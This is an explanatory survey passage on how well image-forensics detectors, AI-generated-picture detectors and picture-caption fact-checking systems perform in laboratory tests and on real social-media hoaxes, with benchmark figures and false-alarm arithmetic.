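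A forger can also keep a real person and replace the background, which could support a false claim about where someone was. Uluirmak and Kurban (2026), in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, made 25,624 images to test detectors on this kind of edit. Existing detectors had AUCs of at most 0.745, and those that map the edited area tended to mark the person instead of the new background. These detectors had been trained mostly on splices, in which the added object is usually the smaller part of the image.

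After further training on the benchmark's pictures, a detector called Mesorch reached an AUC of 0.946, but its F1 on small background edits was still only 0.436. F1 is close to meaningless when the whole background has been edited, because a program can get a perfect score on such a picture by outlining the person and marking everything else, without examining any traces of editing.

### False alarms

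Uluirmak and Kurban also made control pictures, which went through the same resampling, colour adjustment or autoencoder as the fakes but kept their content. At the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate set, the seven existing detectors flagged between 55 and 100 percent of these controls. Most of the detectors flagged untouched photographs about as often, so harmless processing was not the main cause of the false positives. A stricter threshold cut the false positive rate to between 7 and 29 percent, but the detectors then caught only 21 to 67 percent of the fakes.

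The retrained Mesorch did much better, flagging 6 percent of the controls and 88 percent of the fakes. If a picture desk received 1,000 pictures, 50 of them edited, a detector with those rates would flag 44 of the edited pictures and 57 of the unedited ones. *DINO-FIL* (2026) reports a lower false-alarm rate for a detector of AI-filled regions, which flagged 2.8 percent of 9,081 untouched photographs. Those photographs came from the same benchmark as the edited test pictures, and the detector might well make more errors on pictures from an unfamiliar source.

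Genuine photographs that look strange are a harder test. Zhuang and colleagues collected 500 in which perspective or overlap makes the scene look impossible, and counted a false alarm if a detector marked even one pixel as edited. TruFor raised false alarms on 46.6 percent of the photographs, and two detectors did so on all of them. This is a harsh standard, and some of the marked areas were tiny. SIDA had the fewest false alarms, at 1.8 percent, but it also had the lowest IoU of the nine detectors on real edits, so it may just mark very little.

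*Beyond Real or Fake* (2026) presents a system meant to distinguish camera effects, retouching and local tampering. It compares the picture with a reference copy, and in one example it reports that strawberries have replaced the broccoli on a plate. The system could help only a checker who has found the original and wants to know what changed.

### Judging the post from its picture

In 2019, Qi and colleagues trained a network to judge from the picture alone whether a news post is fake. An unaltered photograph with a false caption therefore counts as fake, as does a spliced photograph.

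The researchers used Weibo posts from May 2012 to January 2016, each with one picture. Weibo's official rumour-debunking system had identified 4,749 of the posts as fake, and the state news agency Xinhua had verified the other 4,779 as real. The researchers grouped the posts by event and put each event in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so that the network could not succeed by remembering an event.

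One part of the network analyses frequencies, making a histogram for each of JPEG's 64 patterns, much like the histograms that reveal double compression, to look for signs of editing and repeated saving. The other part analyses the pixels and extracts features at four levels, from lines and colours up to objects. A final step decides how much weight to give each part for each picture.

The network correctly classified 84.6 percent of the pictures, compared with 75.4 percent for the best rival, a general image network adapted to the task. Its accuracy fell to 79.4 percent without the frequency part and to 73.7 percent without the pixel part. Judging by the published precision and recall, it wrongly flagged roughly one in six real-news pictures.

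One objection is that the network learns what rumour posts look like, not whether a picture is true. The paper's own examples support this. The network correctly flagged a photograph of the South Korean president Lee Myung-bak kneeling in prayer, which a post presented as an apology to the nation. The same photograph in an honest report of the prayer would have received the same score, because the network never sees the caption. Another flagged picture illustrated a claim that juice drinks give children leukaemia. It looked ordinary, but its histograms suggested heavy recompression, which is a sign that a picture has been copied many times, not that its caption is false.

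Splitting the data by event does not remove this problem. The fake posts came from a rumour list and the real ones from posts that a news agency had verified, so the two groups may differ in picture quality and style for reasons unrelated to truth. Qi and colleagues tested only on Weibo and gave no separate scores for tampered and misleading pictures. A good test would pair each photograph with one true and one false caption. A network that sees only the picture would be right about exactly half of those posts. Its score could still help decide which posts to check first if striking or widely shared pictures on that platform are more often attached to rumours.

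### What benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark compares detectors fairly under the same conditions, but their ranking may differ on another dataset. In tests by Nichols and colleagues, PSCC-Net and DOLOS performed about equally on one outside dataset after the same training, with F1 scores of 0.256 and 0.260. On another, PSCC-Net led by 0.513 to 0.385.

How researchers save their files can also create a false signal. In the first release of Uluirmak and Kurban's benchmark, the authentic pictures were in a lossless format, while most of the fakes and all the controls were JPEGs. A simple program that looked only at properties such as format and file size flagged every control. Uluirmak and Kurban had first attributed much of the flagging of controls to detectors' sensitivity to recompression. They later gave all versions of a photograph the same format and quality.

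None of these localisation tests includes a caption, so even a perfect detector would find no edits in the Hudson airliner photograph that people shared as flight MH370. The tests also rarely include a forger who tests a picture on the detector before posting it, or a human examiner who can ask the photographer for the original file.

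## Laboratory tests of detectors for generated pictures

A wholly generated picture has no edited region to mark, so a detector gives the whole picture one score. Most test collections hold equal numbers of genuine and generated pictures, so guessing is right half the time. Many published accuracies exceed 90 percent, but the same detectors often do little better than guessing on pictures that circulate as news.

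### Detectors trained on one GAN

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, tested whether a detector could recognise pictures from generators it had never seen. They trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 pictures, half real photographs and half from one GAN, ProGAN. During training, they randomly blurred or compressed some of the pictures so that the classifier could not rely only on traces that such processing destroys. They then tested it on ProGAN and ten other generators.

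Wang and colleagues measured average precision, which, like AUC, needs no threshold. Guessing gives 50 here and perfect ranking gives 100. The detector scored 98.5 on StyleGAN, 98.1 on GauGAN and 88.2 on BigGAN. Without random blurring and compression in training, it scored 67.0 on GauGAN and 72.2 on BigGAN. A variant scored 99.1 on StyleGAN2, which appeared after they first wrote the paper. They expected the detector to keep working on new generators only if those used similar building blocks, and diffusion models soon provided a test of this.

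Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, tested four ProGAN-trained detectors on pictures from 12 generators. The best was a modified version of Wang and colleagues' classifier that avoids shrinking the picture in its first layer. On Stable Diffusion it had an AUC of 0.93 but an accuracy of only 62 percent, because the generated pictures tended to score higher than the photographs but mostly stayed below the threshold. On ADM, another diffusion model, its AUC was 0.57, so even a better threshold would have helped very little.

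After training on Latent Diffusion, the same detector was right 99.7 percent of the time on the closely related Stable Diffusion, but 52.9 percent on ADM and 52.0 percent on ProGAN. Averaging the scores of two detectors, one trained on GAN pictures and the other on diffusion pictures, gave an accuracy of 64.5 percent. Adjusting the threshold with two real and two generated pictures per model raised that to 87.8 percent, but a fact-checker who doesn't know which generator made a picture can't make that adjustment.

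In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023), Ojha, Li and Lee explained why the ProGAN classifier failed. It classified more than 99 percent of genuine photographs as real, but also about 97 percent of the pictures from a latent diffusion model. They concluded that it had learned to recognise GAN output and labelled everything else real.

Ojha and colleagues instead used CLIP, a network that other researchers had trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers. They made these lists for a bank of ProGAN pictures and real photographs, then gave each new picture the label of the pictures in the bank with the closest lists. On diffusion models and other unfamiliar generators, this method was right 82 to 84 percent of the time, against 53 to 58 percent for the trained classifiers. The advantage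 disappeared when they trained CLIP itself further on the ProGAN pictures, which is good evidence for their explanation.

Later detectors have done better on the same kind of test. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 97.3 percent on Ojha and colleagues' benchmark for a detector trained only on ProGAN. But the generators in that benchmark are old. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 published detectors on pictures from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026. The most accurate was right 55.4 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues' detector caught 9.4 percent of the generated pictures. Ojha and colleagues' caught 50.9 percent, but it also flagged 45.2 percent of the genuine ones.

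Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 12,660 pictures from their own collection. The score of Wang and colleagues' design rose to 84.8 percent, not far behind the best score of 88.5 percent, which came from a new detector built by Ding's team. A seven-year-old design can therefore do reasonably well when trained on recent pictures. However, the training pictures included examples from all 26 generators, so these scores don't show how well the detectors would do on pictures from a generator they hadn't been trained on.

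### SPAI, RINE and B-Free

According to *FiSeR* (2026), SPAI is based on the assumption that genuine photographs have a more stable balance of coarse and fine detail than generated pictures. In training, a network learns to fill in missing frequencies in genuine photographs. To judge a new picture, SPAI makes one version with only the coarse detail and one with only the fine detail, then compares the network's descriptions of these with its description of the original. It works on patches and combines the results, so it doesn't have to shrink a large picture and lose traces of generation. *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that SPAI improved on the previous best detector by 5.5 percent in AUC across 13 generators.

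RINE extends the CLIP approach. CLIP processes a picture in a series of blocks. The last ones mostly capture what the picture shows, while earlier ones keep more of the fine detail where generators leave traces. RINE leaves CLIP unchanged and collects a summary from every block, and a small added network learns how much weight to give each feature at each block. Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks for Synthetic Image Detection*, trained RINE on ProGAN pictures of cars, cats, chairs and horses in about eight minutes. Across 20 test sets, it was 10.6 points more accurate than the best earlier detector, Ojha and colleagues', which averaged 80.9 percent.

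*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) introduces B-Free, a detector trained on real photographs and versions of them regenerated with Stable Diffusion, so that each genuine picture has a generated partner with the same subject. If the fakes were mostly fantasy landscapes and the photographs mostly kitchens, a detector could score well by recognising kitchens. With matched pairs, it has to learn the traces of generation. Guillaro and colleagues tested B-Free on 27 generators and found that it handled unfamiliar models and processed pictures better than earlier detectors.

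### Three years of pictures from X

Chrysidis and colleagues tested all three detectors on pictures from CONVEX, their dataset of posts on X. They used the 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that the dataset labels as AI-generated and an equal number of miscaptioned images from the same years. The detectors therefore had to distinguish generated images from real photographs posted on the same platform with false captions, much as a fact-checker has to.

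They also tested three vision-language models, which received only the picture and had to answer "AI" or "real". None of the six systems had any further training. The table gives the results over all three years.

| System | Generated pictures caught | Genuine pictures flagged | Flags that were right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 41.5% | 24.7% | 62.9% | 58.3% |
| RINE | 52.8% | 30.5% | 63.8% | 61.0% |
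| B-Free | 52.7% | 27.8% | 65.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.5% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.3% | 21.2% | 71.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% | 78.6% | 69.9% |

The vision-language models were more accurate than the specialised detectors, and a larger share of the pictures they flagged were in fact generated. But Gemma wrongly flagged more genuine pictures than any other system, and Grok caught slightly fewer generated ones than RINE or B-Free. These two results contradict the conclusion by Chrysidis and colleagues that the vision-language models beat the specialised detectors on every measure.

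By the researchers' own check, about 9 percent of the dataset's "AI-generated" labels and 8 percent of its "miscaptioned" ones were wrong, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 91 percent. Gemma 3 might also have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to help assign the labels, although it could also read the post and the correction then.

All six systems caught fewer generated pictures over the three years. Between the first and last half-years, their catch rates fell by roughly 16 to 36 percentage points. RINE's fell from 74.7 to 39.3 percent, B-Free's from 70.7 to 41.7, Gemma's from 82.2 to 62.2 and Grok's from 61.1 to 45.7. False positive rates hardly changed. By late 2025, RINE's overall accuracy was 54.0 percent.

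The scores most likely fell because people were posting pictures from newer generators. Chrysidis and colleagues also mention that the vision-language models' training data may have included some of the older pictures, which would make their early scores too high. This is less likely to explain the decline in the specialised detectors, whose scores fell the most.

The specialised detectors and the vision-language models sometimes failed on different pictures. All three specialised detectors accepted a clean-looking image of a pope with a rainbow flag as real, but the vision-language models called it AI-generated, perhaps because the scene was implausible. The reverse happened with a picture that supposedly showed Joe Biden.

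### Fakes that posed as evidence

Other collections of pictures "in the wild" come from people who share AI work openly. According to *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), researchers built one of them, WildRF, by searching Reddit, X and Facebook for hashtags such as #midjourney for generated pictures and #nofilter for photographs. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead followed news events, fact checks and the posts these covered. They accepted a picture as generated or edited with AI only if a creator's disclosure, the original photograph, a visible generation mark or a published investigation proved it. The collection contains 600 such pictures and 638 credited photographs of similar subjects.

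The OmniAID detector had a balanced accuracy of 98.6 percent on WildRF but 62.5 percent on the new collection. All ten conventional detectors did worse on the new collection than their averages across eight older benchmarks. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) reports 86.0 percent accuracy on Chameleon, a set of realistic pictures from creative communities, more than 20 points above earlier methods. Given the other detectors' results, that figure probably overstates how accurate the system would be on fake images in news.

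General-purpose vision-language models had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 73.1 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for vision-language models trained for forensics and 58.0 percent for conventional detectors. Gemini 3.8 Flash performed best, detecting 60.0 percent of the fakes and mislabeling only 1.6 percent of the real photographs as fake.

B-Free caught 36.3 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the photographs, a much smaller share than the 27.8 percent it wrongly flagged on X. Labelling errors can explain only part of that gap. The photographs in Yu and colleagues' collection have credits or editorial records, whereas those from X had been misused and were probably reposted many times. The higher false positive rate seems more realistic for anonymous pictures on social media.

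Some of the vision-language models' success came from evidence outside the depicted scene. Yu and colleagues had 126 of the fakes both as they circulated and cropped to the picture itself. Cropping raised the conventional detectors' average catch rate by 5.0 points but lowered that of the general-purpose vision-language models by 12.8. In one case, GPT-5.6 rejected a picture of a train because it carried the watermark of Sora, a video generator, but accepted the cropped version, which had no watermark, as plausible news footage.

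These models also use information about events. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire, while GPT-5.6 accepted it because the light and terrain looked right. Checking a picture against the outcome of an event is sound, but it requires information about that outcome, so it is much less useful an hour after a fire starts.

At least three quarters of the 24 systems accepted 222 of the 600 fakes as real. Small edits were particularly hard to detect. The researchers had the original photograph for 20 edited pictures, and in 17 of these pairs most systems accepted both versions as real. One of the edits removed two parked vehicles from a photograph that someone then submitted as proof that a fire hazard was gone. No system accepted the original and rejected the edited version.

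Running two systems and flagging a picture if either one does is not a reliable way to improve detection. Yu and colleagues tried this with all 80 pairs of a conventional detector and a general-purpose model. Only 35 pairs had better balanced accuracy than the general-purpose model alone, because the conventional detector added false alarms as well as correct detections.

### Why detectors fail

The best-documented cause of detector failure is a generator the detector was not trained on. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a test on scientific figures, a detector called Effort was trained on figures from Google's Nano Banana. It was 97.57 percent accurate on figures from that model but 28.40 percent accurate on figures from a GPT model. When the training set covered both, its average accuracy was 95.58 percent. Developers can therefore keep up by retraining, but only after they obtain pictures from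 each new model.

Generators that share a component can still differ in how hard their pictures are to detect. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 42 generators and found that Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo were harder to detect than FLUX.1-dev, although both use its autoencoder. The decoder may leave similar traces in all three when it enlarges the picture, but the rest of each system also affects the result. In early trials, two older GANs were so easy to detect that Gushchin and colleagues left GANs out of the collection.

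Compression and resizing also make detectors perform worse. Corvi and colleagues cropped their test pictures, shrank them to 200 by 200 pixels and saved them as JPEGs to roughly imitate social media. The best ProGAN-trained detector's average accuracy fell from 75.8 to 61.5 percent, although its AUC hardly changed. Gushchin and colleagues used 35 kinds of processing, from blur to repeated recompression, and applied up to five to each picture. On their hardest pictures, SPAI's AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.54, while RINE's was 0.55, close to chance, even before processing. On the processed pictures, the best of the detectors they had retrained on their own collection reached an AUC of 0.75, and the median vision-language model reached 0.54.

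Processing can also make detectors mistake a genuine photograph for a generated one. The vision-language models in this test flagged more of the genuine photographs after every group of changes. The conventional detectors generally made more errors on both genuine and generated pictures, though repeated compression mainly made them miss more fakes.

The third cause is the file format of the training pictures. Cameras and phones usually save photographs as JPEGs, while generated pictures often come in a lossless format such as PNG. Corvi and colleagues warned that this makes detection look much easier than it is, because a detector can learn to spot JPEG blocks and call everything else fake. That cue disappears once a platform has saved both real and generated pictures as JPEGs. Ding and colleagues therefore saved every picture in their collection as a JPEG and removed the metadata.

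Differences in subject or quality between real and generated pictures can mislead a detector in the same way. For a new collection, Gushchin and colleagues wrote each generator's prompts from descriptions of real photographs and applied the same quality filters to real and generated pictures. The detector RINE had an AUC of 0.97 on GenImage, an older benchmark, but 0.55 on the hardest part of the new collection, where real and generated pictures are closely matched. This suggests that such differences had helped it on GenImage, though newer generators also contributed to the drop.

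Someone can also alter a generated picture to escape detection. Scores on unaltered pictures therefore overstate how well a detector would work against a forger who does this.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of generated pictures and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine ones. No system in the tests by Chrysidis or Yu and colleagues had a catch rate that high. If a platform ran this detector on 10,000 pictures, 200 of them (2 percent) generated, it would flag 190 of the generated pictures and 490 of the 9,800 genuine ones. Only 190 of the 680 flags, or 28 percent, would be right.

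If a detector flags 95 percent of generated pictures and 5 percent of real ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a picture is generated by the ratio of the two rates, which is 19. If 1 picture in 50 is generated, a flag raises the odds from 1:49 to 19:49, a probability of about 28 percent.

On Yu and colleagues' collection, Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged generated pictures at about 38 times the rate it flagged real ones. At those rates, in a set of 10,000 pictures of which 200 are generated, it would correctly flag 120, miss 80 and wrongly flag 154 real pictures, so 44 percent of its flags would be right. On X, GPT-5-mini flagged generated pictures at less than 4 times the rate it flagged real ones. In the same set of 10,000, it would correctly flag 110 pictures and wrongly flag 1,476, so 7 percent of its flags would be right.

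A detector's flags are right much more often when the pictures are already under suspicion. If half the pictures that reach a fact-checker are generated, 95 percent of the first detector's flags are right. Half the pictures in the test on X were also generated, which is why 78.6 percent of GPT-5-mini's flags were right.

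## Laboratory tests of systems that check a picture against its caption

Pixel forensics cannot detect a false caption on an untouched photograph, so researchers have built systems that judge whether a picture and its caption belong together.

### How people make misleading context

Misleading people with a real picture takes little more than an image search to find one that fits the story, and a new caption. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) describes a photograph of a festival ground covered in rubbish. People who posted it dated it to June 2022, after a speech by the climate activist Greta Thunberg, but it was from 2015. *Understanding the Use of Fauxtography on Social Media* (2020) describes an unaltered picture that people used to suggest that migrants heading for the United States in 2018 had burned an American flag.

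Sometimes a photograph is real but its meaning is misrepresented. An example in *Fact-Checking Meets Fauxtography* (Zlatkova, Nakov and Koychev, 2019) shows Donald Trump with his fists in the air at an airport in Pennsylvania on 11 September. A meme falsely presented the gesture as a greeting to a cancer victim.

People also type false claims onto pictures. Software then has to read the text before it can check the claim, as Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2023) explain in *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking*. A forensic test might detect the added text, but anyone can see it, and its presence does not show whether the claim is true.

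Zlatkova and colleagues tried pixel forensics and metadata on pictures from the fact-checking site Snopes, but abandoned both. Of about 100 metadata fields, only five were present in more than half of the pictures. Error level analysis and a splicing detector missed a lion and cub pasted onto a picture of an elephant. Better tools would have detected the lion, but they would still have found no tampering in the picture of the festival ground.

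### Comparing the picture with the caption directly

The simpler kind of system uses only the post itself. It relies on a network such as CLIP, which turns sentences as well as pictures into lists of numbers, all of the same length. Training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results, and |a| is the length of the list when drawn as an arrow. Suppose the lists had only two numbers and a picture of an airliner in water became (3, 4). A caption about a plane in a river, at (4, 3), would score 24/25, or 0.96, and one about a football match, at (4, −3), would score 0. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, and the scores are closer together. In one collection of news pictures, the median score was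 0.27 for true pairs and 0.19 for mismatched ones, according to *Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024).

A false caption can still match its picture, as "the wreck of flight MH370" would match a picture of another airliner in water. Cao and colleagues warned in 2020 that people who spread rumours choose pictures that suit the story, so a similarity score is of little use against them. A single score can also hide a small conflict in a caption that otherwise matches well. *UNMATCH* (2026) therefore compares individual words with small patches of the picture. This could help when a caption names the wrong object, but probably not when it gives the wrong date, because the date is usually not visible in the picture.

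Aneja, Bregler and Nießner (2021) built *COSMOS*, a system that compares a picture with two captions. Software first marks up to ten objects in the picture, and a network scores how well each caption fits each object. They trained the network on 160,000 news pictures to score a picture's own caption above one from another picture, so nobody had to label captions as false. The system reports misuse if both captions point to the same object but differ in meaning.

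If one caption describes a photograph of the Hudson airliner as "US Airways jet after its emergency landing" and another as "wreck of MH370", the system should report a conflict, because both captions refer to the plane but mean different things. A caption about the rescue boats would raise no alarm, because it refers to a different part of the picture. The system was right on 85 percent of 1,700 test pictures, against 77 percent for a method that compared only the text of the captions. It does not determine which caption is false, and it would miss a hoax that both captions repeated.

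### Gathering evidence from the web

The other kind of system looks for evidence outside the post. *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking* (Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz, 2021) describes a system that runs two searches for every post. A reverse image search returns up to 20 pages that contain the picture, and a program compares their titles and captions with the post's caption. A search for the caption returns up to ten pictures, which the program compares with the post's picture. Because many search results are irrelevant, a neural network gives most weight to the evidence most similar to the post. The system also uses CLIP to compare the picture directly with its caption.

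Cao and colleagues list three simpler features that a program can calculate from a reverse image search. The MH370 picture shows how each would work.

The first feature, timespan, is the gap between the post's date and the date of the picture's earliest known copy. The airliner landed in the Hudson in January 2009 and MH370 vanished in March 2014, so the gap is just over five years, which any sensible threshold would flag. But a newspaper marking the fifth anniversary of the Hudson landing could legitimately have printed a five-year-old picture too. A better test compares the date of the earliest copy with the date of the event in the caption. A picture that existed in 2009 can't show a crash in 2014, but it fits an article about the 2009 landing.

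Inter-claim similarity compares the caption with the text of the pages that the search finds. Suppose the caption is "Wreck of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370" and a page has the title "US Airways flight 1549 in the Hudson River". Without "of", "in" and "the", the caption has five words and the title has six, and they share only "flight". Counting words therefore gives a cosine similarity of 1/√30, or 0.18. But the search may also return pages that repeat the hoax. A page titled "Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 found" would score 0.8 and make the false caption look well supported.

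The platform credibility check is meant to deal with such pages. A program looks up each site in the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which had assessed more than 2,700 outlets, and calculates the share of pages that come from reliable outlets. The date is still the strongest evidence in this case, because every page that repeats the hoax is newer than the disappearance.

None of these features settles the case of Hillary Clinton on the stairs. A timespan threshold strict enough to flag the roughly six-month-old picture would also flag an accurate article that recalled her slip. The other two features would count in the post's favour, because the Reuters and Getty captions would match it and both agencies are reliable. A checker has to test the claim about her health independently of the picture.

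### Early scores

Zlatkova and colleagues tested features of this kind on 1,233 pairs of a picture and a claim. The 641 false pairs and 197 of the true ones came from Snopes, and the other 395 true ones came from Reuters' annual lists of the best news photographs. The researchers removed fact-checking sites from the search results because those sites would have revealed the answer.

On the Snopes pairs alone, the system was right 63.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 80.1 percent when the test included Reuters pictures, but this figure probably overstates its ability, because every Reuters pair is true and a program can do well by recognising Reuters' style. The claim's text alone gave an accuracy of 74.9 percent on the mixed set, but only 57.1 percent on the Snopes pairs.

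The system also got help from people who had already exposed some of the pictures. Its most informative features included the word "fake" in the headlines of reliable outlets and the tag "hoax", which Google's software had attached to some of the images. Neither clue would exist in the first hours of a new hoax. The collection also omits some of the clearest cases of misleading context, because the researchers included only claims that Snopes had rated "True" or "False", not those rated "Miscaptioned".

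### Pairs that software mismatched

There are too few fact-checked hoaxes to train a large network, so researchers make false pairs of pictures and captions. Pairs made by giving each caption a random picture are too easy to spot. In *NewsCLIPpings*, by Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), CLIP picked the right news picture out of five 97.4 percent of the time. Changing the names in the text leaves clues in the language. Luo and colleagues trained a model only on the names in an earlier collection of altered articles. In one test it picked the genuine article out of two 90 percent of the time without seeing the picture, compared with 93 percent for the original system, which did see it.

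For their own collection, Luo and colleagues used software to pair real news captions with other real news pictures. The software looked for pictures with a similar subject, the same person on another occasion or a similar scene. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after the earthquake and tsunami, it found pictures of a flood in New York and a highway wrecked by an earthquake in Chile. Each caption appears once with its own picture and once with a wrong one, so a system cannot tell from the text alone whether the two match.

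The standard version has 85,360 pairs. CLIP, after further training on them, was right 60 percent of the time. People who were not allowed to use a search engine were right 65.6 percent of the time on a sample of 200. They accepted nearly all the true pairs but recognised only 35 percent of the false ones.

Systems that did search the web scored much higher. Abdelnabi and colleagues' system was 84.7 percent accurate. SNIFFER, which uses a vision-language model, reached 88.4 percent, and RED-DOT, which learns to pick out the relevant evidence, reached 90.3 percent.

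In 2024 Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a much simpler program, MUSE, could match them. It takes the picture, the caption, and the closest picture and text from the search, and calculates the cosine similarity of each of the six pairs. A small classifier then uses those six numbers to predict whether the picture and caption match. MUSE was right 90.0 percent of the time, and AITR, a larger system that also uses those numbers, reached 93.3 percent. MUSE does not extract dates or check whether two names match. It seems to work because the true picture-caption pairs come from the BBC, *The Guardian*, *USA Today* and *The Washington Post*, and a search for a picture from one of these often finds the article it came from.

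### Real hoaxes

Most false pairs in these tests come from automatic matching, which may make them a poor stand-in for deception. The software does not select pictures to support a particular false belief, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that producing malicious pairs would take more effort. The captions in their false pairs are also true sentences from news reports, whereas a hoaxer usually has a suitable picture and writes a false caption for it.

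The VERITE test set has 338 pictures with their true captions, and the same 338 with false captions that Snopes or Reuters had debunked. Another 324 pairs combine a true caption with a related but wrong picture found through Google. The researchers reworded the captions into a common form and removed words such as "supposedly" that would give the false ones away. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained MUSE and AITR on automatically matched pairs, then tested them on VERITE. The table gives the share of each kind of pair that the two systems classified correctly.

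| Kind of pair | MUSE | AITR |
|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings, true | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| NewsCLIPpings, mismatched by software | 87.7% | 93.3% |
| VERITE, true | 89.9% | 92.3% |
| VERITE, true caption with a wrong picture | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| VERITE, real picture with a hoax caption | 12.4% | 13.0% |

MUSE flagged 12.4 percent of the hoaxes and 10.1 percent of the true pairs, so its flags did little to tell hoaxes from true pairs among those that people had actually circulated. Across both kinds of pair, both systems were right about 51 percent of the time.

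The similarity between the caption and the text from the search explains part of this failure. In NewsCLIPpings, the median similarity was 0.63 for true pairs and 0.32 for false ones. In VERITE, it was 0.32 for true pairs and 0.46 for hoaxes, the reverse of the pattern the systems had learned. A likely reason is that once a hoax has spread, many pages that show the picture repeat the false caption, if only to debunk it.

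The objection therefore holds for scores on automatically matched pairs, which are very little guide to how well a system detects hoaxes. Artificial training data can still be useful, however. *VERITE* also used CLIP to pair real news pictures with false captions written by people on Reddit, and adding these pairs to the training data raised accuracy on the test set by 9.2 percent. Cao and colleagues describe an attempt to imitate a careful deceiver, in which one network picks convincing false details for a picture while another learns to detect them, much as in a GAN.

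Other test sets also contain shortcuts. The VERITE researchers examined 200 pairs from the COSMOS test set and judged that in 41 percent the picture merely illustrated a false claim, so a program could ignore the picture. Programs that read only the text had beaten ones that also used the picture. *NepOOC-M* (2026) reports that text often gives the answer away in a Nepali-English collection too, largely because of how the collection was built. Systems also tend to do poorly on kinds of news that were absent from their training data, a weakness that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address in *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training*.

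### Vision-language models with web evidence

Recent systems usually pass the search results to a vision-language model. Unlike MUSE, such a model can detect when a page about the picture gives a different city or year from the caption. *Fact or Fake?* (2026) describes several of these systems. SNIFFER checks the caption against the picture and then against outside evidence, and explains its verdict. TRUST-VL was trained on worked examples of fact-checking that cover false text, misleading pictures and mismatches between text and picture. MDAM3 combines a web search with a detector for AI-generated content, which is useful because a checker seldom knows in advance which kind of fake a post contains.

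A fair test has to hide the fact checks that are already online when researchers collect a hoax, because a system with a search engine can copy their verdicts. *VeriTaS* (2026) excludes all evidence published after the claim. Its latest test uses claims from the first quarter of 2026, so they could not have been in the models' training data. It ran each model once with web search and once without. Gemini 3 Flash, a mid-sized model, did better than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in both conditions, while Llama 4 Maverick did worst of the language models, even with search. A larger model is evidently not always the better fact-checker, although a single run per model is weak evidence if the scores are close.

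Finding relevant pages is easier than proving a claim. *SAFE-MR* (2026) gives the example of a real aerial photograph of a flood, captioned with a false place and date. A search for the caption might find a news report about a flood in the place it names. That report could be accurate without showing that the photograph was taken there, and copies of it on other websites would add no evidence. An earlier publication of the photograph would settle the question, and a landmark that identifies the place might too.

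The caption can also mislead the model. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) found that false text led vision-language models to give wrong answers about pictures when they would otherwise have answered correctly. This is a problem for a fact-checking system because the caption it checks may be false. It would probably be safer to have the model describe the picture before it receives the caption.

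### True reports with a picture that is wrong in one detail

Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *MIC*, study pictures that accompany a true report but conflict with it in one detail. A human fact-checker needs background knowledge to spot such errors. In one real case, a checker used Nigerian driving rules to show that a picture of Muslims praying on a road in Abuja was AI-generated.

To make test material, Zeng and colleagues took 4,406 news photographs with their captions and used an AI image tool to change one detail in each photograph, such as a flag, a road sign, a uniform or the vegetation. They call the altered pictures AI-generated, though each began as a photograph. Each caption appears twice, once with the original picture and once with the altered one. The system being tested must decide whether the picture matches the caption. If it doesn't, the system must also name the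 type of error, describe the detail and explain the conflict.

The MIC system started as Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open vision-language model. It first learned to imitate correct answers. In a second stage, it produced eight answers to each question, and a program scored them on whether the verdict, error type and format were correct and on how closely the description and explanation matched the reference. Training then made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

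Zeng and colleagues report Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for consistent and inconsistent pairs. A program that labelled every pair consistent would get 33. MIC scored 94.9, and 90.3 on inserted details it had not seen in training. On the same two tests, GPT-5.4-mini scored 53.9 and 53.0, and Qwen3-VL-30B, the best of the other models, scored 64.0 and 63.1.

MIC had the advantage of training on pairs made in the same way as the test pairs. An AI tool had also processed every inconsistent picture and none of the consistent ones, so a system could score well by detecting AI traces and ignoring the caption. MIC does use the caption, since its score fell when the researchers removed it. But its results also dropped noticeably on pictures from a different image generator, which suggests that it had partly learned to detect traces specific to the first one.

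The researchers examined 30 of MIC's errors. MIC had missed a cultural detail in 11 of them and assigned something to the wrong country or brand in nine. It does not search the web, so it has no information more recent than its training data. It might therefore reject a genuine photograph of a police uniform introduced after that data was collected.

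## Experiments on what viewers notice and believe

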